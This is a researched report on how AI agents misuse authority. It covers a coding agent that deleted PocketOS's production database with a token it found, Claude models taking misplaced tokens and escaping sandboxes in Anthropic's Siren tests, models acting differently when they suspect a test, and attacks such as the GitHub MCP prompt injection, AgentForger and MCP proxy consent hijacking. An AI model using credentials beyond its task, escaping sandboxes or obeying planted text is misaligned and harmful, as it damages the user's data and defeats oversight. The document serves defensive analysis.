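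Fresh approval could stop the payment if Tomas saw the new account number on his phone and knew it wasn't Ruth's. But he might approve it without looking, especially after dozens of routine requests. Ganesan lists this approval fatigue among the design's limits and calls for user studies of how carefully people read such prompts.

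## Agents that use credentials not given for the task

An agent can misuse a credential even when nobody is attacking it. During a legitimate task, a service rejects one of the agent's requests, and the agent looks for a way around the rejection. It finds another credential on the machine that works and uses it to continue, even though that credential was meant for a different purpose.

### Possession and permission

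Suppose the expense assistant needs Ruth's new bank details, but someone has reduced the permissions on its token for the personnel system. The system rejects the request with status 403 and the error "insufficient scope". The assistant then searches the server it runs on, finds an administrator's key in an old settings file, and gets the bank details by repeating the request with that key.

The personnel system correctly confirmed that the key was genuine and covered the request. But the company had put the key there for a maintenance program, and nobody had decided that the expense assistant could act as an administrator. Services treat possession of a key as evidence of permission because people mostly hold keys that someone gave them. That evidence is much weaker for an agent that can search a whole disk, since it can pick up any key left there.

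Let *G* be the set of credentials that a principal gave the agent for a task, and *R* the set of credentials the agent can reach. When the agent presents a credential *c* to perform an action *a*, the service checks that:

valid(*c*) and *a* ∈ scope(*c*)

Authorization also requires that *c* ∈ *G*. The service usually can't check this, because *G* exists only in the principal's intentions or, at best, in the operator's records. The failure is possible whenever *R* contains a credential that is not in *G*.

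A 403 error means the service has determined that the agent's authority doesn't cover the request, so using a second credential overrides that decision. A 401 may only mean that the agent lacks valid proof of its authority, in which case the user can sign in again. The agent should report either error and wait.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported an outage of more than 30 hours.

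Most of the details come from PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane wrote the post the day after the deletion, before anyone knew whether Railway, the company's cloud provider, could recover the data. In Crane's account:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch.
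2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage at Railway.
3. It looked for a token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway one deletion request, which Railway carried out without asking for confirmation. The volume contained the production data and its backups.

Crane says that nobody at PocketOS knew the token could delete volumes, and that they would never have stored it if they had known.

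*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, confirms the technical part of the story. The agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine, and Railway treated the agent's request like one from any other program. The token had account scope, Railway's broadest, which covers everything in the customer's account.

| Part of the story | Basis |
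|---|---|
| The agent used a token it had found on the user's machine | Crane and Railway |
| The token had access to the whole account | Crane and Railway |
| The agent was working on staging and met a credential mismatch | Crane |
| PocketOS had created the token only for managing domains | Crane |
| Nobody at PocketOS knew that the token could delete volumes | Crane |

Abdelwahab also writes that nobody told the agent to delete a database and that it chose to do so as a step toward fixing an unrelated problem. Railway's records would contain the request but not the agent's task, so this part of the account probably relies on Crane too.

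The two accounts conflict on whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full authority. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but acknowledges that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious. These limits determine where a token works, and Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for OAuth, which Railway offers to outside applications. PocketOS's customer-facing domains presumably belonged to its production environment, so a token limited to that environment might still have been able to delete the production volume, although it could not have affected the rest of the account.

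Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and helped customers reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reported the recovery. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, and the company extended this to deletions requested by programs.

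Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion and published its answer as a "confession". The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is poor evidence of its reasons, because a language model can compose a plausible explanation from the conversation, including the commands it ran and the rules it received. Logs can confirm those commands and rules, but not that a guess about staging led to the deletion. As Crane quotes it, the answer also lists four faults, including a failure to read Railway's documentation, but omits the most important identity failure, which is that the agent took a token meant for something else.

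### Unapproved tokens in Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic saw Claude Opus 4.6 take credentials in this way before releasing it. Its *System Card* (February 2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes two cases from staff who tried late training versions.

In one case, someone asked the model to open a pull request, a proposal to change code, on GitHub. The model was not signed in. It searched an internal system, found a misplaced GitHub access token and used it, although it knew the token belonged to a different user. The person had authorized the pull request, but GitHub normally attributes a request made with a personal token to the token's owner, in this case a colleague who had no part in it.

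In the second case, the model needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a token for the chat service Slack on the computer it was running on, and used it to post a question to a help bot in a public channel under its user's name. This token belonged to the agent's own user, and Anthropic notes that someone had deliberately given the model broad permissions on that computer, so it's less clear that the model went beyond what the user had allowed. Still, permission to use a computer is not obviously permission to post publicly as its owner, and colleagues reading the channel would have thought that a person had asked the question.

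Staff also saw the model misuse an internal tool by changing a setting whose name included a warning that anyone who used it for anything other than its intended purpose would be fired. Because the model could see this warning, ignorance of the rule can't explain the misuse.

An automated monitor checked about 10% of the model's actions in Anthropic's internal coding work and found occasional further cases of the model aggressively collecting authentication tokens. Anthropic does not report how often this happened. Overall, Anthropic judged the model less likely than its predecessors to take directly destructive actions, and about as trustworthy as Claude Opus 4.5.

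### How often models use what they find

Anthropic later built a test, Siren, to measure this kind of behavior (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). The test gives a model a routine task in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. The researchers deliberately weaken the sandbox and place something useful outside it.

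The test has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* ("Anthropic launches the Siren honeypot system"; 杨, 2026). The item outside the sandbox may be a credential, a file or a simulated internet service. Some instructions add urgency or encourage the model to search, but none tells it to leave the sandbox or permits it to use anything outside. A second, stronger sandbox surrounds the first and protects real systems. The models run without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

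Anthropic counts three behaviors separately: reaching outside the sandbox, using credentials or files found there, and using them without reasonable justification. Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* ("Anthropic set 1,700 traps for Claude to see whether it escapes"), reports that the rate of the third and most serious behavior was 25.8% for the older model Claude Mythos 5 and between 0.6% and 1.6% for the newest models, which 杨 identifies as Claude Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series. These rates combine credentials with files, so the rate for credentials alone could be higher or lower. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Mythos 5.2 was less prone to escape in controlled tests.

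The newest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They are much less likely than earlier models to misuse what they find, but they still often go where they could find a credential. A credential can leak once the agent has read it, even if the agent never uses it.

These rates are useful for comparing models under the same conditions and for testing remedies, but they don't predict how often an agent will take a credential in ordinary work. Most tasks don't come with a broken sandbox and a useful key just outside it, and real deployments may have safeguards that the test removes.

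Another difficulty is that models often suspect they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a separate set of audits in which Anthropic examined models' internal activity. Awareness of a test seemed to shape one of the model's choices in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior.

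The newest models' low rates in Siren may be misleading, because a model could behave better when it suspects a test. Suspecting a test could also make a model behave worse, since it may take more risks if it thinks nothing is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet, and Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

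Test awareness probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had almost the same awareness scores in the audits, but in Siren, Mythos 5.1 used outside resources without justification in 12.7% of scenarios, while no model in the Claude 5.5 series exceeded 1.6%. The awareness scores and the misuse rates come from different tests, so this is only weak evidence that the newer models behave better. Mythos 5's rate of 25.8% shows that a model will misuse what it finds under these conditions, but a rate near zero can't show that a model won't do so elsewhere.

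### Excess zeal or careless provisioning

One explanation for these failures is that models try too hard to finish their tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes incidents in which another model took reckless measures to complete a difficult task. All the severe incidents involved early versions, which predated some of Anthropic's most effective training changes. This and the drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 suggest that training can help. Anthropic has not fully established what caused the drop, although 杨 reports that training on examples and exercises with boundaries may have contributed.

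Instructions also help, at least in tests. When Anthropic described the sandbox and its limits to the models and told them to stop and report if they lacked permission, their attempts to reach outside it fell by 68% to 96%. PocketOS's rules, as Crane quotes them, were less specific. One prohibited destructive commands in Git, a tool that tracks changes to code, unless the user had asked for them. An agent could infer that it shouldn't delete a volume either, but none of the quoted rules mentioned borrowed credentials.

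Clearer rules might have prevented the PocketOS deletion, but they don't seem to work in some settings. Anthropic found that prompting could reduce some of Opus 4.6's excess initiative in coding, but not when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface.

The other explanation is careless provisioning. PocketOS had left a long-lived token with access to its whole account in a file that the agent could read, and Railway's setup process had made such a token easy to create by mistake. Without that token or another like it, the agent could not have deleted the volume. Crane argues that enforcement belongs in token systems and the services themselves, because a model may not follow its instructions.

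In a group of incidents in 2026, Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, but also to motivated reasoning and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The two explanations are compatible, and their remedies affect different parts of the problem. If agents encounter *n* situations in which a found credential would help, and use it with probability *p* each time, the expected number of misuses is:

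*E* = *n* × *p*

Training and instructions reduce *p*, and better provisioning reduces *n*. If a large company's agents met 10,000 such situations a year, the company could expect ten misuses even if *p* were only 0.1%, and one might be as serious as the PocketOS deletion. But an agent can't misuse a credential it can't reach, whatever the value of *p*. Anthropic makes this point about leaks in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, saying that a credential that never enters the sandbox can't leak from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or the model itself.

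Provisioning should therefore come first, and it also doesn't depend on predicting what a model will try. Anthropic observes in an engineering article that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes around restrictions, including ones nobody thought to write down. The aim is to make *R* as close to *G* as possible. For PocketOS, that would have meant keeping the domain token off the machine where the agent worked, or limiting the token's scope to domains.

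Railway now recommends its MCP server, which gives agents short-lived tokens for the projects a user selects and leaves no token on the disk. But an agent that finds an old token on the same machine can still send requests to Railway directly, as the agent at PocketOS did. Abdelwahab's claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong. A company that adopts the server also has to find and revoke its old tokens.

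Some credentials have to stay within an agent's reach. An agent that operates a person's browser can use every account the person is signed in to, and rules about secret files don't prevent this. Prompting also failed to restrain Opus 4.6 in this kind of work. A separate browser profile, signed in only to the accounts the task needs, would keep the agent out of the others.

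## Confused deputies: when an agent's authority serves someone else

An agent that uses only the credentials its owner gave it can still do harm with them, as the expense assistant did when it told Piet about Ruth's claims. Such an agent is called a *confused deputy*, after Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which described a program that destroyed a company's billing records.

### Hardy's compiler

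Hardy calls it a "nearly true story", with some details changed. It took place in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics about its use in a file in the same directory, so Tymshare gave it a license to write anywhere in SYSX.

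Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a license to write in SYSX. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler had two sources of authority: its own license, for the statistics, and the user's permissions, for the debugging output. It had no way to specify which one the operating system should apply. Checking the compiler's identity could not have helped, because the operating system had identified it correctly and its license was genuine. A stronger login for the user would not have helped either.

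Hardy goes through the obvious repairs:

- The compiler could have rejected file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there.
- It could have rejected names in SYSX, but someone with proper access might want output there, and the directory's name didn't exist when programmers wrote the code.
- It could have rejected the billing file by name, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

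The code was correct when its programmers wrote it but became unsafe when Tymshare added the license. Someone would have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file to notice this.

Tymshare then added a command that let a program state which of its two authorities it was using. A request for the billing file under the user's authority would now fail. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and the system had permissions other than file access, so the fix was hard to extend to other cases.

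### Ambient authority and capabilities

The compiler's license was ambient authority because it applied to every file the compiler wrote, no matter who had chosen the file. The user supplied only a file name, which anyone could type, and the operating system allowed the write under the compiler's license.

Hardy's answer was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. Nobody can make one by typing a name. With capabilities, the compiler would work like this:

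1. Tymshare gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and no access to the rest of SYSX.
2. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name.
3. The compiler writes the statistics with its own capability and the debugging output with the user's.

The user has no capability for the billing file, so they can't pass one to the compiler. The compiler doesn't need a list of sensitive files, and it can't mix up its two authorities because each is tied to a particular file.

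An agent's access token usually grants authority without specifying which item to use it on. A token for a whole mailbox lets the agent read any message, but the agent still has to name the message it wants, and that name can come from any source.

Hardy had a commercial interest in capabilities because his employer, Key Logic, had built an operating system on them and patented parts of it. He reports in the paper that capability systems were usually smaller than conventional ones, but he gives no measurements. His argument about the compiler doesn't depend on that claim.

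### The formal condition

Siu and colleagues express the problem with a set of permissions, *R*, in which the pair (*a*, *b*) means that *a* may access *b*. An agent that accesses a target is a confused deputy when:

(*user*, *target*) ∉ *R* and (*agent*, *target*) ∈ *R*

In one example, an authenticated employee asks an agent to show all employees' salaries. The employee isn't allowed to access the human resources database, but the agent is, because it does administrative work there. If the agent runs the query with its own permissions, the database receives a valid request from an approved program and returns the salaries. The agent should instead run the query with the employee's permissions, so that the database refuses it.

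Siu and colleagues classify this as a failure to authorize the source of an instruction. But the employee is authenticated, and the source condition in their combined formula accepts any authenticated source. Their information-flow condition would catch the query instead, because it compares the person who asked with the database that receives the request. A company that only verifies who is speaking to its agent would therefore miss this failure.

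*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) adds the requirement that the request cause the deputy to act. This excludes wrong-purpose cases, such as the assistant looking at Ruth's leave record.

Both definitions also cover some cases where nothing is wrong, because companies often build programs to do things for people that those people aren't allowed to do themselves. In the expense example, Ruth can't make payments from the company's account, but the agents can, and they pay her because she submitted a claim. Hardy's compiler fits the definitions even when it writes to its statistics file properly, since the user who runs it has no right to write to that file.

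The definitions should also require that nobody with authority over the resource agreed to this use of it. The expense company agreed to pay claims that a manager had approved, but nobody agreed to show the payroll to every employee who asked. If a service would have refused the requester directly, that is a reason to look for such an agreement, but it doesn't yet prove a failure.

### Three ways to borrow authority

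| Who borrows the authority | How | Whose authority | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signed-in user who lacks the permission | Asks the agent | The agent's | Whether this user may have the result |
| The author of a document, message or web page | Writes text that the agent reads | Usually the user's | Whether this author may direct the action |
| The sender of a web link | Causes the user's browser to make a request | The user's login or earlier consent | Whether the user meant to make the request |

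The employee who asks for salaries needs no technical skill. Quarkslab, a security company, gives a similar example of a medical AI assistant that summarizes records for patients but leaks other patients' records when someone asks for them. The AI assistant in the Instagram recovery case also used its power to reset passwords on behalf of people who had no right to the accounts.

Some tools can't check a requester's permissions because they don't identify the requester. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 working MCP servers on the internet, 3,233 of which offered their tools without any authentication. Most of the unauthenticated servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one, meant for a company's internal use, let anyone who connected query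 more than 5,000 customer records.

### The GitHub MCP case

In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated how a stranger can exploit a user's authority through text that the user's agent reads. GitHub offers an MCP server that lets agents work in a user's repositories. Some repositories are private, but anyone with a GitHub account can usually file an *issue*, such as a bug report, on a public one.

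Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test in which a user connected Claude Desktop to a GitHub account with a public repository and private ones, which the researchers had set up for the demonstration. The researchers put instructions in an issue on the public repository. The user then asked the agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues there. The agent read the planted issue, collected information from the private repositories and published it in a proposed change to the public repository, where anyone could read it. The information included the names of private projects, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

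GitHub received valid requests from an agent the user had connected, and the user had permission to read the private repositories and write to the public one. Nobody checked whether the issue's author had the right to direct the agent to the private repositories. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many choose to always allow them.

Invariant Labs points out that the server's code had no flaw and that GitHub could not solve the problem alone. It recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would have stopped this leak. The company, which sells software that enforces such rules, says the limit maintains full functionality within authorized boundaries. But many legitimate tasks involve two repositories, such as when a change in one project requires a change in another, and an agent under this rule could not complete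 them in one session.

GitHub (2025) announced in August that its MCP server would scan data going to and from public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This closes a common route for stolen credentials, but a scanner that looks for keys would probably not have stopped the leak of the user's salary or travel plans.

### Confused deputy or prompt injection?

Writers disagree about what to call the GitHub case. Siu and colleagues define a confused deputy by comparing the agent's permissions with those of the user who started the task. This user owned the private repositories, so the case doesn't meet their condition. It fits their separate definition of indirect prompt injection, in which an unauthenticated source supplies the instruction and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* also treats it as prompt injection, and attributes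 the danger to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out.

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) calls it the "classic confused-deputy pattern" when an attacker's text leads an agent to misuse its authority. Pan (2026) agrees in *Prompt Injection Is a Confused Deputy, Not a Content-Filtering Problem*, and argues that the common finding after such incidents, that someone tricked the model, describes only the symptom.

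The disagreement is about who counts as the requester. If the requester is the repositories' owner, nobody obtained anything beyond their permissions, but if it is the issue's author, a stranger obtained private data through a program that had access to it.

The answer affects which fix a company tries. Pan writes that companies usually respond to prompt injection by filtering for malicious instructions, and calls this a treadmill because attackers can keep rewording them. Calling the agent a confused deputy draws attention to the authority it held while it read the issue, but that label can mislead too. A company might fix the salary example by checking the signed-in user's permissions before each action, but every step of the GitHub leak would have passed that check. A company that treats the issue's author as the requester avoids this mistake, because it has to ask what that author was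 allowed to do.

### AgentForger

An attacker can use a web link to act with a user's authority without persuading anyone. When someone is signed in to a website, the browser attaches proof of the login to each request it sends there. If a link from elsewhere triggers a request, the website may accept it as the user's own. Web developers call this *cross-site request forgery*. The usual defense is to require a secret value that an outsider's link can't supply, or to ask the user to confirm.

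On July 23, 2026, the security company Zenity announced a flaw of this kind in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents in *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider*, and named the flaw AgentForger. Workspace Agents can use services such as Outlook, Slack and Google Drive, and can run on a schedule. To create an agent, a user normally describes it in a chat with a builder, reviews the result, decides which actions need approval, tests the agent and publishes it.

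The research group Zenity Labs found two missing checks in this process. A link could contain instructions for the builder, and the page submitted them as soon as it opened, without asking the signed-in user to confirm. The builder also let those instructions change security settings. An outsider could therefore turn off the rule that should have stopped the attack, which required a person to approve sensitive actions.

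In Zenity Labs' test, one click produced a working agent that took further instructions from an outsider's emails. The user had already connected the email account to ChatGPT, so no consent screen appeared. The preview ran the agent on the real accounts, though users might expect it to be a harmless trial. The attack worked only on someone who was signed in, had access to Workspace Agents and had connected at least one service. Zenity Labs reported the flaw on June 4, and OpenAI fixed it on June 8. According to Zenity, every organization that used Workspace Agents could have been attacked until then, but its report covers only the company's own test.

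Ordinary request forgery performs a single action, such as changing an address, but AgentForger created a program that had standing access to the user's accounts and kept running on a schedule after the user closed the page. From then on, the attack also worked through planted text, because the program used the user's authority to follow instructions in each new email.

Browsers with built-in agents have similar weaknesses. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) reports attacks on several such browsers that resembled request forgery, including some that leaked data from one website to another. Conventional browsers keep websites apart, but an agent that reads one site while the user is signed in to others can carry information or instructions between them.

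### The consent problem in MCP proxies

Earlier consent, like a login, can serve the wrong party. Many MCP servers are *proxies*, which connect agents to a service that existed before MCP. Of 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested in detail, 81 worked this way. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* explains that servers do this because MCP clients often need to register automatically with an authorization server, but only 27 of the 660 that the company tested allowed it. The proxy therefore accepts the registrations itself and signs in to the service with its own fixed client ID, which is the same for every client.

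Suppose Ruth connects her assistant to the company's accounting service through such a proxy. The accounting service asks for her consent and stores a cookie in her browser recording that she approved the proxy. An outsider then registers a different client with the proxy and gets Ruth to open a link that starts a sign-in for that client. The accounting service receives a request with the proxy's usual ID, finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. The proxy sends the resulting authorization code to the outsider's client, which can exchange it for a token and act in Ruth's account, even though she agreed to give access only to her own assistant.

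Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists four conditions that must all hold for this to work:

- The proxy uses one fixed client ID with the service.
- New clients can register with the proxy automatically.
- The service remembers earlier consent in a cookie.
- The proxy doesn't obtain consent for each client before it sends the user to the service.

The required remedy removes the last condition. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a proxy with a fixed client ID must obtain the user's consent for every automatically registered client before it forwards the request. The procedure is as follows:

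1. The proxy keeps a list of the clients that each user has approved, and checks it first.
2. If the client is new, the proxy shows a page with the client's name, the permissions it wants and the address that will receive the code.
3. After the user approves, the proxy creates a random value that works only once and ties it to that user's browser.
4. When the service sends the browser back, the proxy checks that the value matches, and refuses the request if it doesn't.

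The last two steps matter because a consent page alone can fail. The payment company Square had one, but its proxy did not check that the same browser approved the client and completed the sign-in. An attacker could approve their own client, then have the victim complete the remaining steps without ever seeing the consent page. Square's first fix restricted the addresses that new clients could register but left existing clients unchanged, so the attack still worked with those.

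Obsidian Security reported this and similar flaws to several companies in July and August 2025, and says the companies had fixed them by late September. MCP added explicit guidance that November, but the problem continued. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026) records a missing consent check in all versions before 3.2.0 of FastMCP, a software kit for building MCP servers. GitLab's *GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx* (2025) had listed another confused-deputy flaw in the same kit five months earlier.

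It isn't clear how common the flaw is. Zhou and colleagues found at least one authentication flaw in each of the 119 servers, but they counted many kinds of flaw and tested only servers that allow automatic registration. MCP deprecated that form of registration in July 2026, but proxies that still support it can have the flaw.

Ordinary code in the proxy and the accounting service makes all the relevant decisions in this attack, so a language model that could recognize every malicious instruction would not prevent it.

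### Where capabilities work and where they fall short

Some papers claim that their designs completely solve the confused deputy problem. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) states that its framework, Skillware, "eliminates the confused deputy vulnerability" by replacing ambient authority with capabilities. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) says that its design prevents the problem by limiting an agent to the permissions that everyone in the delegation chain has.

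Capabilities do work when the user specifies which resource a request concerns. If an employee asks for a summary of one file, the assistant's software can give the agent a capability for that file alone, and no text in the file can grant it another. In the GitHub case, the user had named the public repository. An agent with a capability for only that repository could have read the planted issue but could not have opened the private repositories.

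Some software developers use "capability" differently from Hardy, to mean the list of tools an agent may call. Mellafe Zuvic examined three widely used packages for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payments. By default, all three limit which tools are available, but none checks whether the values in a call are authorized. In a test with a simulated merchant, LangChain ran a call that changed the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. The agent was allowed to use the tool, and the account number was free text, much like the file name in Hardy's compiler. A capability in Hardy's sense would have covered one particular account.

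Capabilities are not enough when the agent has to choose which object to act on. An employee who asks an assistant to "find the third-quarter budget and email it to the accountant" hasn't specified a file or an address, so the assistant needs to be able to search many files, read the address book and send mail. If one of those files contains a different address, the assistant already has every capability it needs to send the budget there.

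Hardy's compiler was easier to protect because its programmers decided in advance which capability went with which output, and no user input could change that. An agent's model makes that decision while it works, after reading text from people whose interests may differ from the user's. Each capability still identifies one resource, but planted text can influence which capabilities the model uses and how it combines them.

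Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant whose user asks it to order the ingredients for a recipe. The recipe's web page says to pay with a particular card. The assistant is allowed to use that card, and the purchase serves the user's task, but they call this a violation because only the user should choose the card. However, their combined formula allows an instruction from an unauthenticated source if the action serves the task, so the payment would meet its source condition. Without this exception, the assistant couldn't follow the recipe's own instructions, such as the oven temperature.

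Separate capabilities for each card don't help if the assistant has all of them. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proposes tying capabilities to a purpose, which would probably stop an assistant that is buying food from opening medical records. But buying the ingredients is a legitimate purpose for either card. The user could instead choose a card before the assistant opens the web page, and the software could then give the assistant a capability for that card alone. Capabilities would then work, because the assistant would have only the one it needs, but the user would have to answer one more question.

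Limiting an agent to shared permissions has a different gap. It works in the salary example, because the employee and the agent don't both have access to the payroll. It fails in the GitHub case, because the chain contained only the owner and the owner's agent, not the issue's author, and both could read the private repositories. The rule can also block legitimate work. If Ruth counted as part of the chain behind her expense claim, the payments agent could never pay her, because she has no permission to make payments.

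### Are language models inherently confusable?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that any remedy will be complete. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C and published by the centre in December 2025, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never interprets the contents of a field as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token, or piece of text, from all the text before it, regardless of who wrote it.

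David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In his view, developers can fix a conventional confused deputy, but with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. He advises them to assume that an attacker who can influence the model can use any tool it controls, and to constrain those tools with ordinary code. If the remaining risk is too high for a system, a language model may not be suitable for it.

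Mellafe Zuvic summarizes tests of 27 models in which planted text presented an unauthorized action as part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, and the 15 leading ones in 19%. Gemini 3.1 Pro never attempted it, while GLM-4.5-Air always did. Wording also mattered. Mistral Large attempted the action in 3% of trials when the text made a crude demand and in 46% when the text presented the action as part of the task. The tests used one researcher's examples and a single exchange each, so a score of zero can't show that a model is safe from a more persistent attacker.

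The contrast with conventional deputies is less sharp than David C suggests. Hardy's compiler was just as confusable, since it couldn't distinguish a harmless file name from a dangerous one. The capability solution took away the compiler's access to the billing file but didn't make it any better at telling file names apart. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) argues for optimism on these grounds and recommends capabilities for managing the "confusable deputies" it expects agents to become. Mellafe Zuvic similarly accepts that the model may obey an attacker, and would have separate code refuse the unauthorized action. He adds that this contains the damage but does not fix the model.

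These positions are compatible when the resource a task needs is known in advance, because even a model that can be confused can't leak a repository it has no access to. David C's argument is stronger for open-ended tasks, where the agent needs broad access to choose what to use. The recipe also shows that perfectly separating instructions from data would not be enough, because the user wants the assistant to follow some of the instructions on the page. Systems that track where each piece of data came from can restrict what a stranger's text may influence, but someone still has to decide which influences to allow.

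David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule he credits to a discussion between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista. After reading a stranger's GitHub issue, the agent could do only what the stranger could do, which doesn't include opening private repositories. The rule protects against planted text even when nobody can tell whether the text is malicious.

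Limiting an agent to the privileges of whoever wrote the text it reads also removes abilities that some tasks require. An agent that reads a supplier's invoice would have only the supplier's privileges, and a supplier can't pay itself from the customer's account. The company could instead let the agent extract the amount and account number. Ordinary code would then compare both with the company's records, and an employee would have to approve any account the company has not paid before. The agent would save the employee some typing, but it could no longer pay a new supplier on its own.

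## Authority and attribution lost between agents

An employee's approval of a payment may pass through several agents before the money is sent. At each handover, one agent usually writes a new instruction for the next, and that instruction can leave out a limit or the name of the person who set it. The result can then be something nobody authorized, even if every agent follows its instructions correctly.

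### How a read-only task becomes a payment

Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked an orchestrator to summarize the invoices in an inbox. The orchestrator passed a stranger's emailed payment request to a finance sub-agent but did not pass on the read-only limit, and the payment service accepted the sub-agent's valid credential.

The sub-agent received an ordinary request from the agent it worked for, with nothing to show that the idea came from a stranger or that the user only wanted a summary. A more cautious sub-agent might have asked the orchestrator to confirm, but the email had already misled the orchestrator. The payment service received even less information, only the credential and the payment details.

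The limit was easy to lose because the user only implied it with the word "summarize", and no system had recorded it in a form software could check. Surapani and colleagues call such a record an *authorization envelope*. It lists the permitted operations, objects and recipients, the period in which they are allowed, and how many times agents may pass the task on. Without one, each model that shortens or rewrites the task has to keep the limit in the text.

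The same thing can happen without an attacker. For example, the expense assistant forwarded Ruth's €480 hotel bill but left out the €240 limit that Tomas had approved.

Commercial platforms don't necessarily prevent this. Surapani and colleagues studied the documentation of Amazon Bedrock Agents, a cloud service on which one agent can call another. Amazon's access system checks every call against the permissions assigned to the agent's role. The second agent does not receive a narrower version of the authority the user delegated, and its credential does not identify the user.

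### How logs lose track of who acted

A handover can also lose the names of the people and agents involved. How the payments agent signs in determines what the payment service can record about Ruth's payment.

| The agent signs in with | The log shows | The log can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Tomas's own login | Tomas paid €480 | That an agent was involved |
| The agent's own credential | The payments agent paid €480 | Whose approval it relied on |
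| A delegated token | The payments agent paid €480 for Tomas | Whether Tomas approved that amount |

*Back to the Future*, a post by two NIST identity specialists, reports that people commonly give agents their personal or company logins. Agents that run on an employee's computer often work under the employee's account too. According to the post, this undermines *non-repudiation*, which means that a party can't credibly deny an action it took. If the log contains only the employee's name, they may be unable to prove that an agent made a payment. They could also make a payment themselves and blame the agent.

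An agent with its own credential avoids that confusion, but the log may still not show which person was responsible. Surapani and colleagues consider an authenticated call that can't be traced to a person more dangerous than an unauthenticated one, because it passes every formal check and looks legitimate. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata, in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

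Reconstructing one payment may also require several logs. The chat platform logs Tomas's approval, the assistant's server logs the handover, and the payment service logs the transfer. An auditor can connect these records only if all three still exist and share an identifier. An attacker who controls an agent might delete the evidence, so the agent shouldn't be able to change its own log.

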